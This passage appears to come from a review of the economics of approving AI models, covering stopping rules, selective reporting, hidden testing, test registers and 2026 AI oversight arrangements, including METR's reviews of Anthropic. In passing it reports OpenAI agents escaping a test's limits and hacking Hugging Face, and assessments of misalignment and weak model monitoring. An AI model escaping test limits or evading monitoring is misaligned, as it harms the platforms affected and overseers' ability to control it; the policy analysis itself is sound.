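So far the regulator has had to choose one standard and keep it. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, lets it commit to any rule and finds that a fixed standard isn't the best rule. When the developer is about to quit, the regulator can offer a slightly lower standard. As long as the new standard is still above the threshold, the regulator gains from any approval that follows, whereas it would get nothing if the developer quit.

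The best rule depends only on the current evidence and its lowest point so far. The standard stays fixed until the developer would otherwise quit. From then on, it falls each time the evidence reaches a new low, by just enough to keep the developer going, and it never rises, even if results improve. Once the evidence falls to a fixed low point, the regulator lets the developer quit.

Suppose testing costs the developer 0.1 a month and the standard starts at 0.97. The developer would normally quit at a posterior of 0.32, so the standard starts to fall there. If the posterior drops to 0.28, the standard falls to 0.95. If the posterior drops to 0.22, the standard reaches 0.9, where approval is worth nothing to the regulator, and testing ends.

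This raises the share of models that win approval from 27% to about 38%, and the regulator's payoff from 0.19 to about 0.24. False approvals rise from 0.8% to about 1.4% of all models. The developer's payoff doesn't change, because at each new low the rule leaves it indifferent between continuing and quitting. About 5.6% of the models approved after the standard starts to fall are unsafe, compared with 3% of the others. McClellan predicts that, in general, errors are more common among projects that took a long time to win approval.

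McClellan shows that, if the developer has no private information, the best rule's outcome is still an equilibrium outcome when the regulator can't commit and is free to raise the standard as results improve. The best rule doesn't depend on the prior, but the best fixed standard rises with it, so a regulator that has promised a fixed standard will want to raise it after good results.

McClellan's real-world example is Alzheimer's disease. In 2018, after many failed trials had discouraged companies, the FDA proposed dropping one of the criteria for a successful trial. This fits the theory, although McClellan notes that the failures involved many different drugs, not one drug tested repeatedly. A regulator that had given in to industry pressure might have done the same, so the example can't show which explanation is right.

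### When the developer knows more than it has shown

A developer may have private reasons for optimism or doubt about its model before the official tests begin. The regulator would like to hold a promising model to a lower standard, but a developer with doubts would then claim to be optimistic too.

Under McClellan's solution, a developer that reports high confidence gets a low initial standard, but the standard jumps if the evidence falls to a set failure point. Testing can then continue, and the standard gradually comes down again. A developer with private doubts thinks it is more likely to reach the failure point, so it finds this option less attractive. This solution requires a regulator that can commit to the rules.

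The FDA introduced two expedited programs, Fast Track in 1988 and Accelerated Approval in 1992. Both require less evidence, and the FDA can remove a drug from either program if later trials have disappointing results. Xu, Lopomo and colleagues (2025) model companies that have private information about their testing costs, and find that the best policy may include conditional approval and some leniency at the final stage.

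Expensive testing can help the regulator when the developer has private information. A developer that has to pay for its own trials is less willing to start them for a model it secretly doubts. McClellan offers this as a reason to make companies, rather than the government, pay for drug trials.

In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) use an entry fee to deter developers who know their product is bad. The developer pays the fee, tests for as long as it likes and collects a reward that depends on the evidence. For a reward paid only at the end, they prove that no stopping rule lets the developer of a bad product make a profit in expectation if and only if the reward divided by the entry fee is an e-process.

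In the running example, an unsafe model has at most a one-in-nine chance of ever reaching the standard of 0.9, so an entry cost of 0.11 makes trying unprofitable. If the standard is 0.97, the chance is at most 3.1%, and an entry cost of 0.031 is enough to deter the developer. The regulator doesn't need a prior for this, and it may also set its own rule for ending the tests, such as a review deadline. But continuing to test costs nothing in Chugg and colleagues' model, so their contract doesn't address developers quitting too early.

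### Paying for tests instead of lowering the standard

A regulator could keep good models in testing by sharing the cost. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a regulator that refunds part of a company's testing costs if the product wins approval. The required evidence stays the same, and an e-process limits false approvals however long testing lasts. In simulations based on antibiotic development, the scheme raised social utility by more than 35% compared with standard non-sequential trials. That gain combines the effects of the subsidy and sequential testing. The measure of social utility also gives every approval the same benefit, so only the limit on false approvals accounts for harm from bad products.

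A testing subsidy can leave the regulator worse off. Suppose the standard is 0.97, testing costs 0.1 a month, and the regulator pays half of this whether or not the model is approved. The developer then gives up only when the posterior falls to 0.14, and its chance of approval rises from 27% to 43%. The value of approvals to the regulator rises from 0.191 to 0.304, but the subsidy costs it 0.217, so its net payoff falls to 0.087. The combined payoff of the regulator and developer rises from 0.248 to 0.306, so the subsidy makes sense for a government that values both payoffs, but not for an agency with a fixed budget and a narrow mandate.

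### When the regulator can stop too

In all these arrangements, the regulator waits for the developer to apply or give up. In Urgun and Whitmeyer's extension, the regulator can decide at any time, but each month of waiting leaves it worse off. The developer still commits to a disclosure policy.

Tests that stop at a posterior of exactly 0.9 are now not worth the regulator's wait, so the developer must offer more. Suppose waiting costs the regulator 0.02 a month and the developer promises to keep testing until the posterior reaches 0.92. The regulator will wait at first, but it will refuse to continue if the posterior falls to about 0.24. The developer, whose own cost is also 0.02 a month, would have preferred to continue until the posterior fell to about 0.04.

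Transparency can now hurt the developer, because the regulator can see bad results early and refuse. Suppose the developer instead stays silent for four months and then publishes everything at once. A regulator that thinks the results are worth waiting for sees all four months together. If the developer had published every week, the regulator might have refused after two bad months and never seen a late recovery. Clock domination permits this silence, since the public never learns results sooner than it would under the transparent schedule.

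This is why Urgun and Whitmeyer need the stricter version of clock domination, which they call an "unbanked" disclosure clock. Over any interval, the clock may advance by no more than the time that passes:

$$C_t - C_s \le t - s \quad \text{for all } s \le t,$$

where $C_t$ is the clock's reading at date $t$. Any delay that silence or noise causes is therefore permanent.

Under this condition, any equilibrium can be replaced with the transparent version described earlier, which delivers the same evidence at full speed and then stops permanently (Theorem 6.6).

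The regulator still waits until the end under the transparent version. If it preferred to stop early there, it could have stopped at the same posterior under the original policy. Delay never decreases, so the delay by that point would have been no greater than the delay by the end. Stopping early would therefore have been at least as attractive under the original policy, but the regulator chose to wait.

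Both sides save the time that garbling wasted. If the original policy took six months on average to deliver three months' worth of evidence, the transparent version takes three. At a waiting cost of 0.02 a month, the regulator saves 0.06, and the developer's cost of delay falls too. But the regulator only gets the same evidence sooner. To get a higher standard, it still needs a binding promise of its own or a credible threat to walk away.

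## Hidden tests and selective reporting

So far we have assumed that the regulator knows which tests the developer ran, even when the developer garbled the results. But a developer can also run tests in secret and report only the ones that went well. The reported results are real, but a regulator that assumes they are the only results will approve too many unsafe models.

Safe models pass the test three times out of four, and unsafe ones pass once out of four. Two passes in two runs have a likelihood ratio of 9, which is enough for approval. A developer could submit the same report after running the test ten times and picking out two passes. In that case, the likelihood ratio is only 1.3, because nearly every safe model passes at least twice in ten runs, and so do 76% of unsafe ones. The posterior should then be 0.57.

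Choosing when to stop also becomes more dangerous when the developer can discard failed records. A developer that tests until the posterior reaches 0.9 or 0.1 wins approval for 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. If it can discard a failed record and start again, for up to three attempts, almost every safe model produces a successful record, as do 27% of unsafe ones, and only 79% of the models with such a record are safe. The earlier limit of one unsafe model in nine holds whenever the developer chooses to stop, but only if it can't discard its record.

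### Why silence can give a developer away

A regulator that knows a result exists can learn a lot from not seeing it. Suppose the regulator allows a wider release when its posterior is higher. The developer has run one private test, which left its own posterior at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, all equally likely. It can publish the result with proof or keep quiet, but it can't forge a result.

If every developer kept quiet, the regulator would assume the average, 0.5, so developers at 0.7 and 0.9 would do better to publish. Once they do, only developers at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 are silent, so the regulator's posterior after silence falls to 0.3, and the developer at 0.5 publishes too. The average of the remaining two is 0.2, so the developer at 0.3 publishes. Only the worst result stays unpublished, and the regulator can work out what it is.

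Economists call this unravelling. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, traces it to work by Grossman, Hart and Milgrom in 1980 and 1981. Unravelling requires that disclosure costs nothing, that the regulator can verify the evidence, and that everyone knows the developer has some.

The last requirement is the most likely to fail. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't. Their posterior is still 0.5, and they are silent because they have no results to report. The regulator's posterior after silence is now 0.41, so developers at 0.3 and 0.1 can raise theirs by withholding their results. Dye described this exception in 1985, and many later models of concealment build on it.

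A developer that designs its own test can plan for being able to hide a bad result. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2022) studies a test that sometimes produces no evidence, so a sender with a bad result can pretend to have none. If the chance of getting no evidence is high enough, the sender chooses a test that shows only whether quality is above or below a cutoff.

### Knowing how long testing lasted

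Henry and Ottaviani note that the drug company in their model could observe its results in private without changing the outcome, provided it could prove what it found and the regulator could see how long the research lasted.

When evidence arrives at a steady rate, the length of testing determines how much evidence there is. If the regulator knows that testing lasted ten weeks and the developer publishes six weeks of results, the regulator can assume the worst about the other four. The developer also can't hide a record by discarding it and starting again, because the regulator would see that testing had lasted longer than the published record.

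When the regulator can't see how much research a developer has done, the developer may have to do more just to look honest. In a 2009 paper, Henry studied a company that decides in advance how much costly research to do. If the amount is hidden, the company does more research so that it has more results to choose from. The regulator expects this, and unravelling then leads the company to reveal all its results. The regulator ends up better informed, but the company pays for the extra research.

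### How people respond to selected evidence

All these arguments assume a regulator that discounts correctly. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in a laboratory. One participant, the sender, saw the truth and a pool of noisy signals about it, and could show some of the signals to a second participant, who had to guess the truth. The sender wanted the guess to be as high as possible. Senders could show at most one or three signals, from a pool that ranged from that number up to 50.

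Senders who could show everything often held back bad signals. When they had many more signals than they could show, they rarely left a space empty, and they showed their best ones. Receivers became more skeptical as the pool of signals grew, but not enough. Their errors were about as large when senders selected evidence as when senders withheld it, but selection did more damage overall because it was much more common.

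The participants knew how many signals the sender had, but a regulator often won't know this. A minority of senders were also more honest than the theory predicts, refusing to show high signals when they knew the truth was low.

Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring senders to disclose a fixed number of results achieves little when the senders have many to choose from. For example, a developer with fifty results can meet a requirement to disclose three without showing a bad one.

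### When hidden testing helps the regulator

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) shows that a regulator can be better off not seeing every test, even when testing is free, because a developer that must report everything may choose to find out less.

Her model suits a product already in use, such as a drug under study after approval. Suppose an AI model is in use and has a 0.9 probability of being safe. The regulator gains 1 from keeping a safe model in use and loses 4 from keeping an unsafe one, so it would withdraw the model if the posterior fell below 0.8. The developer also gains 1 from keeping a safe model and loses from keeping an unsafe one, perhaps through lawsuits, but it loses less than 4, so its threshold for withdrawal is lower.

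The developer can test for up to two months. If the model is safe, proof of safety arrives at random at a rate of 1 a month. If it is unsafe, proof of danger arrives at a rate of 0.5 a month. Since proof of safety tends to come sooner, a lack of news counts against the model. After $t$ months without news, the odds that it is safe are

$$9 \times e^{-(1-0.5)t}.$$

The odds fall to 4 to 1, the regulator's threshold, after $2\ln(9/4) \approx 1.62$ months. At two months they are 3.3 to 1, which is a posterior probability of 0.768, and the regulator would withdraw the model.

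If the regulator observes the tests, a developer with no news at 1.62 months must decide whether to keep testing. If it stops, the model stays in use. If it continues, it may find proof of danger, which it would want to know about. But it may also find nothing, and the regulator would then withdraw a model the developer would rather keep.

At that point the model is safe with probability 0.8, and a safe model has a 68.5% chance of producing no proof in the remaining 0.38 months. If the developer continues, it therefore loses 0.8 × 0.685 = 0.548 on average from lost safe models. But no unsafe model stays in use, which avoids an average loss of 0.2 times the developer's loss from an unsafe model. These two amounts are equal when the loss from an unsafe model is 2.74, which corresponds to a threshold of 2.74/3.74, or about 0.733. A developer with a lower threshold stops at 1.62 months.

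Now suppose the tests are hidden. The developer tests for the full two months. If it finds proof of danger, it publishes it, and both sides want to withdraw the model. Otherwise it publishes nothing. The regulator then infers that the tests found no proof of danger, so its odds that the model is safe rise to $9 \times e^{0.5 \times 2} = 24.5$ to 1, a posterior of 0.961, and it keeps the model in use.

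The table compares a developer that loses 1 from keeping an unsafe model with one that loses 3.

| Developer's threshold | Tests | Testing without news ends at | Safe models kept | Unsafe models kept | Regulator's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Observed | 1.62 months | 100% | 44% | 0.722 | 0.856 |
| 0.5 | Hidden | 2 months | 100% | 37% | 0.753 | 0.863 |
| 0.75 | Observed | 2 months | 86% | 0% | 0.778 | 0.778 |
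| 0.75 | Hidden | 2 months | 100% | 37% | 0.753 | 0.790 |

Hidden testing helps both sides when the developer's threshold is 0.5. The extra testing exposes some unsafe models, and the developer reports them because it doesn't want to keep them either. A developer with a threshold of 0.75 would have tested until the deadline anyway, so secrecy only lets it hide the lack of news. Hiding it harms the regulator when the developer's threshold is between 0.733 and 0.768. Above 0.768, the developer also wants to withdraw a model that has produced no news, and hidden and observed testing lead to the same decisions.

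The regulator gains more from secrecy when the developer cares less about safety, because a careless developer is the one that would avoid further tests if the regulator were watching.

### How fragile the benefit is

Hidden testing works in this example only because the developer also withholds proof of safety. If it published such proof, the regulator would know that silence meant no news. The regulator's posterior after silence would then be 0.768, and it would withdraw the model. The usual unravelling doesn't happen because a developer with proof of safety already gets what it wants by staying silent.

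This arrangement can easily break down. If delay hurts the developer, it reports proof of safety at once. A developer also has a reason to publish if it isn't sure how strict the regulator is. In either case, the outcome is the same as under observed testing. The same happens in another equilibrium, where the regulator withdraws any model whose developer stays silent. Herresthal finds that the benefit can persist despite some impatience if evidence builds up gradually, as in the Brownian stream of the earlier sections, but only for some combinations of thresholds and deadlines.

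The benefit also requires the developer to care somewhat about safety. A developer that gains 1 from approval whether or not the model is safe, as in the running example, does no extra testing in private. If the regulator would keep the model without evidence, this developer runs no tests under either system.

Hidden testing is a greater risk for a regulator that would refuse approval without evidence. Suppose the prior in Herresthal's example is 0.75 instead of 0.9 and the developer's threshold is 0.5. When testing is observed, the developer tests until the deadline because it has nothing to lose, and the regulator's payoff is 0.65. When testing is hidden, the developer again reports only proof of danger in the equilibrium it prefers. The regulator's posterior after silence is 0.89, so it approves, and its payoff falls to 0.38.

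### Secret tests after a public one

A developer might run an agreed public test and then run more tests in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that commits to one public experiment and can then run more in secret, publishing whichever results it likes. The sender knows how many extra experiments it can run, but the receiver may not.

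If the receiver does know how many tests the developer can run, secrecy makes no difference. For example, if everyone knows that the developer can run exactly three more tests, it can run three uninformative ones and publish all the results. This proves that it has hidden nothing, so it gets the same payoff as if it had promised not to test further.

If the regulator doesn't know the number, the outcome depends on whether the developer could gain from more evidence after the public test. In the running example, the best one-shot test leaves the posterior at either 0 or 0.9, and the developer can't gain from more evidence at either value. Dai and colleagues call such beliefs "credible", meaning that the sender wouldn't do better by revealing any state that the belief still allows. The developer can therefore still use this test and win approval 55.6% of the time.

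This changes when the regulator can also choose a restricted release. In the earlier example, the regulator preferred a restricted release to refusal when its posterior was above 0.3, and the developer valued it half as much as full approval. The developer's best public test then leaves the posterior at 0.3 two-thirds of the time and at 0.9 one-third of the time, which gives the developer a payoff of 0.667.

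At 0.3, however, the developer has a reason to run a decisive test in secret. If the model is safe, which happens 30% of the time, the developer publishes the proof and gets full approval. If not, it says nothing and keeps the restricted release. This raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.65. A regulator that suspects this can no longer grant the restricted release at 0.3, because a silent developer may have learned that its model is unsafe.

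Dai and colleagues prove that in cases like this the sender can't always reach its full-commitment payoff. For example, it falls short if the receiver thinks the number of extra experiments is equally likely to be anything from zero to some large enough limit. A sender can copy another sender who has one fewer experiment, use the spare experiment to learn the truth, and publish only good news. If full-commitment payoffs were possible, each additional experiment would therefore raise the sender's payoff, and with enough experiments the total gain would exceed the most that any sender can get.

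Lou reaches a stronger conclusion for a sender that can run any number of private experiments. This sender can hide later results, but to publish any result it must also publish all earlier ones. The regulator can then end up only with beliefs that give the sender no reason to keep testing in secret. In the restricted-release example, these beliefs are 0 and anything from 0.9 up, so the developer gives up on the restricted release and aims for full approval. It succeeds 55.6% of the time, and its payoff falls from 0.667 to 0.556.

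The regulator is better off. At 0.3 it gained nothing from the restricted release, and it now reaches 0.9, where a release of either kind is worth something to it, 55.6% of the time instead of 33.3%. Lou's own example is a professor who could use public evidence to win a small pay raise half the time. When the dean can't see all the evidence, the professor aims for a large raise and gets it a quarter of the time. (The paper prints 40%, but the test it describes gives 25%.)

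### When every test is secret

Arieli and Stewart also remove the public test. Their sender designs all its experiments in private and publishes whichever results it chooses, and the receiver doesn't know how many experiments there were. The sender can still match its full-commitment payoff because it uses a stricter test to make up for the receiver discounting each good result.

In the running example, suppose the developer can always run one test and, after each test, has a 50% chance of being able to run another. It uses a test that always passes a safe model and passes an unsafe one with probability 1/17. It repeats the test as often as it can and publishes a single pass if it gets one. If the developer had run the test only once, a pass would justify a posterior of 0.944. With repeated tests, an unsafe model has a one in nine chance of passing at least once. The regulator accounts for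 this, reaches a posterior of exactly 0.9, and approves. The developer's chance of approval is 55.6%, the same as with the best public test.

The developer must always be able to run at least one test. If one developer in ten can't run any, those developers have no results to report. The regulator can't approve developers who report nothing, because every developer with a failed test would then report nothing too. Some safe models therefore go unapproved, and the highest possible chance of approval falls to 50%.

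Arieli and Stewart's main theorem gives the sender its full-commitment payoff under the restricted release too. This seems to contradict Dai and colleagues, but the two results rest on different assumptions about how the regulator may respond to evidence it didn't expect. Under the main theorem, the regulator may respond with any belief, so it could refuse a developer that unexpectedly published conclusive proof of safety. That threat would deter the secret decisive test. Dai and colleagues rule out the threat by requiring the regulator to believe conclusive proof.

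Their assumption is more natural, since it is hard to imagine a regulator refusing a model because its developer had proved it safe. In a November 2026 revision, Arieli and Stewart add a version of their result in which the receiver must respect conclusive evidence. For a sender that cares only about the decision, the condition they need is equivalent to all the beliefs being credible. The two papers now largely agree that selective reporting needn't hurt a developer facing a yes-or-no decision, but can when the regulator has an option in between.

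The disagreement would matter less if no test were conclusive. Arieli and Stewart point out that requiring the receiver to respect conclusive proof changes nothing if every experiment leaves some minimum probability on each state. A regulator who saw unexpectedly good results could then suspect the developer of hiding worse ones.

These are the best outcomes for the developer, and there may be others. Dai and colleagues find that when the number of possible secret tests is unlimited, there is an equilibrium in which the receiver assumes the worst about any evidence short of proof. The sender then does best to reveal the truth in its public experiment. In the running example, this would lower the developer's chance of approval to 50% and raise the regulator's payoff from 0 to 0.5. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, likewise find that when evidence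 is costly, the receiver always prefers the sender to gather it in secret.

### What a register of tests would change

A register lists every test before it starts, so the regulator knows what evidence exists and can treat a missing result as a bad one. In principle, publishing the results could remain voluntary. Herresthal cites a 2009 model of medical trials by Dahm, González and Porteiro in which a compulsory register and a voluntary results database together produce full transparency, although companies invest less in research than with the database alone.

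The strongest practical reason for a register is that regulators may not be skeptical enough without one. When the developer has three hidden attempts at reaching 0.9, a regulator that accepts its successful record at face value loses 0.72 per model on average, compared with 0 if it can see all the attempts. A perfectly rational regulator would refuse, but the participants in Farina and colleagues' experiment were consistently too trusting. But a register doesn't raise the regulator's payoff above 0 in the running example, because the developer can still stop at 0.9.

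Medicine offers some evidence on how registers work. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (2019) found no sign of widespread manipulation in the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register. Phase III trials, the last before approval, did have suspiciously many good results, but much of the excess arose because companies continued only with drugs that had done well in phase II. This selection didn't fully explain the excess among smaller companies, and the number of their results also jumped at the conventional threshold for significance. The findings are encouraging, but they don't cover unregistered trials.

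Companies also report late. Of 4,209 trials due to report results to the FDA in 2018 and 2019, about 41% met the one-year deadline, according to figures that Dai and colleagues cite. A late result still counts against a company if the regulator knows the trial took place, which is a reason to enforce registration even where publication is hard to enforce.

A developer could also run its tests first and register only the ones that worked. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) describes researchers who collect and analyze their data, then submit a matching plan and pretend they collected the data afterward. This would be easier with a software test than with a clinical trial, which needs patients and hospitals. The paper also warns against treating every unreported test as a problem. If a developer ran ten tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks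 and reported one, the other nine matter a great deal to any claim about cyberattacks, but they don't weaken a separate claim about biology that rests on its own test.

Herresthal's objection applies even to a register that works perfectly. Once a model is in use and the regulator is content to leave it there, a register may lead the developer to avoid a test whose result might worry the regulator but not the developer. Neither would then learn about the more serious dangers the test could have revealed. This is much less of a concern before approval, because a developer that the regulator would otherwise refuse has to produce evidence. The case for compulsory registration is therefore stronger for tests that support an application than for tests of a model already in use.

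For AI models in use, Herresthal suggests a compromise in which the developer tests in private but the regulator sees the full record with some fixed probability. The best probability is the highest one that doesn't discourage the developer from testing until the deadline. In her model with the numbers used above, it is about 9% for a developer with a threshold of 0.5 and about 50% for one with a threshold of 0.7. In the second case, the regulator's payoff is 0.765, compared with 0.753 if it never sees the record and 0.722 if it always does. To set the probability correctly, the regulator must know how much the developer cares about safety. The developer has a reason to understate this, because the regulator would then see its record less often.

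## What AI developers show governments, and who sets the timetable

As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires an AI developer to get a general-purpose model approved before release. The EU and California require developers of the largest models to report on them, and several developers let government bodies test their models before release under voluntary agreements. The developer nearly always decides when testing ends. The clearest exception came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its Claude models.

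| Arrangement | What officials receive | Who can demand more | Who ends testing | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Documentation, a report on each model, incident reports | The European Commission | The developer, though the Commission can later restrict or recall a model | No |
| California and New York laws | Safety frameworks and incident reports | State officials, when enforcing the law | The developer | No |
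| US testing agreements | Models with few or no guardrails | Terms undisclosed | Terms undisclosed | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Access for up to 30 days | Nobody | The developer | No |
| US export controls | Whatever the government asks for | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | In effect, for two models in June 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Access by agreement | Nobody | The developer | No |

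None of the published rules requires a developer to register its tests before running them.

### Laws that require a report

The EU's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers to obtain evidence. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 promise to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time it goes on the market. The report doesn't need the office's approval.

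The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before then, it had to negotiate with developers. PPC Land (2026) reported that on June 1 the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model launched in April whose abilities had alarmed officials in Washington and Brussels.

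California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer may redact trade secrets, but it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

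Under these laws a model goes on sale unless someone acts to stop it, which can remove the developer's reason to produce evidence. In the running example, approval at the prior of 0.5 is worth −4 to the regulator. If the model were already on sale and ordering a withdrawal would reduce the regulator's payoff by 5 through litigation and political conflict, the regulator would leave it on sale. The developer would then gain nothing from further tests. A reporting law therefore has to require evidence that a developer would produce voluntarily if it needed approval.

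### Testing by agreement

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to supply models with limited or no guardrails, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done in 2024. This lets officials test abilities that a model's refusals would otherwise hide. The tests cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The government disclosed neither the terms of the agreements nor what it would do if a model did badly.

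The White House's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second voluntary channel. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which may get it before the public does. The order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, and it gives the government no power to extend the 30 days.

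Officials and companies had argued over that number. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reported that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. In the running example, with a signal-to-noise ratio κ of 1 per month and every result published, only 0.2% of models would reach a posterior of 0.9 within 14 days, about 4% within 30 days and 27% within 90. A government team testing intensively might learn much faster, but a fixed window would still limit officials to questions they can answer in that time.

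The order also differs from most of the models so far in who holds the evidence. In those models, the developer produces the results and the regulator reads them. Under the order, the government runs its own classified tests and shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may know less than officials about how its AI model performed.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement, and it can easily lose access. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time the company had left it out, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described British fears that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

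Later that month the White House asked that the US review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before any British tests (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By then Anthropic had declined to submit a second model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its access to models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

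The British institute may still get access before release but have less time to test than it used to, if its tests have to wait for the American ones and the developer doesn't move its release date. The institute has no legal power to insist on more time. In a House of Commons (2026) letter that September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She wrote after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

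### The order to withdraw two models

On June 12, ten days after an executive order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department let them return on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as licensing in practice. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of users.

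For those 19 days the government decided whether Anthropic's models could be on the market, and Anthropic couldn't release them just by ending its tests. The government had announced no approval standard, so the closest match among Henry and Ottaviani's three arrangements is the one without commitment, under which developers give up earliest. But a company that has already paid to train a frontier model is unlikely to abandon it, so the more immediate effect is uncertainty about when it can start selling.

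### What METR saw and the public did not

The best record of partial disclosure comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR cannot block a release, but its 2026 reviews of Anthropic document what the company showed it and how much of that the public could see.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed on the company's evidence alone, but agreed because of information that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own test results. A regulator that did no testing would have had to wait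 for other people's results.

METR (2026) examined the same model's potential for sabotage in a separate review. It received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, so it could check whether the missing text mattered.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) made a broader case that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

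Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", where a model has goals its developer didn't intend. Examples that appeared only in the internal version made Anthropic's monitoring of its models look weaker than the public evidence had suggested, as a skeptical regulator would have guessed.

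METR got much more for its next assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the terms. Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact non-public information. METR didn't ask to test the unreleased models itself.

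METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised the team. Readers can't narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

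The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the company's August claims with the internal evidence. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in its amended filing to sell shares, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic made that decision itself, and no official body had to agree to it or could have required it sooner.

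The August report also contained something close to the coarse labels that Urgun and Whitmeyer count as garbling. According to Brinsa, the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, and in it Anthropic said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public wording was as consistent with 1.3 as with 1.97, a difference that would matter to a reader worried about acceleration.

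### How to read a redaction

The unravelling argument gives a reason to assume the worst about anything a developer withholds, but it holds only if developers have no reason to withhold a result other than that it is unfavourable. If publishing results would help competitors, a developer has a reason to withhold good and bad results alike, so a redaction reveals much less about what was redacted. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even someone who saw it might not know which way to change their view.

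METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, which they wouldn't have known if Anthropic had left it out without saying so. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence.

Developers don't always redact this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company escape its control. Except where METR noted otherwise, they redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But that study dealt with a different risk, and evidence about how to speed up research is probably more useful to a rival.

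Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic on November 27 for the unredacted assessment. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, again citing commercial reasons. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by December 11. He accepted there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that it didn't apply to confidential disclosure to a committee. Disclosing in confidence would avoid most of the competitive harm. If Anthropic refused again, it could still cite the risk of a leak, but the committee would have more reason to wonder about the contents.

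### Pressure to finish early

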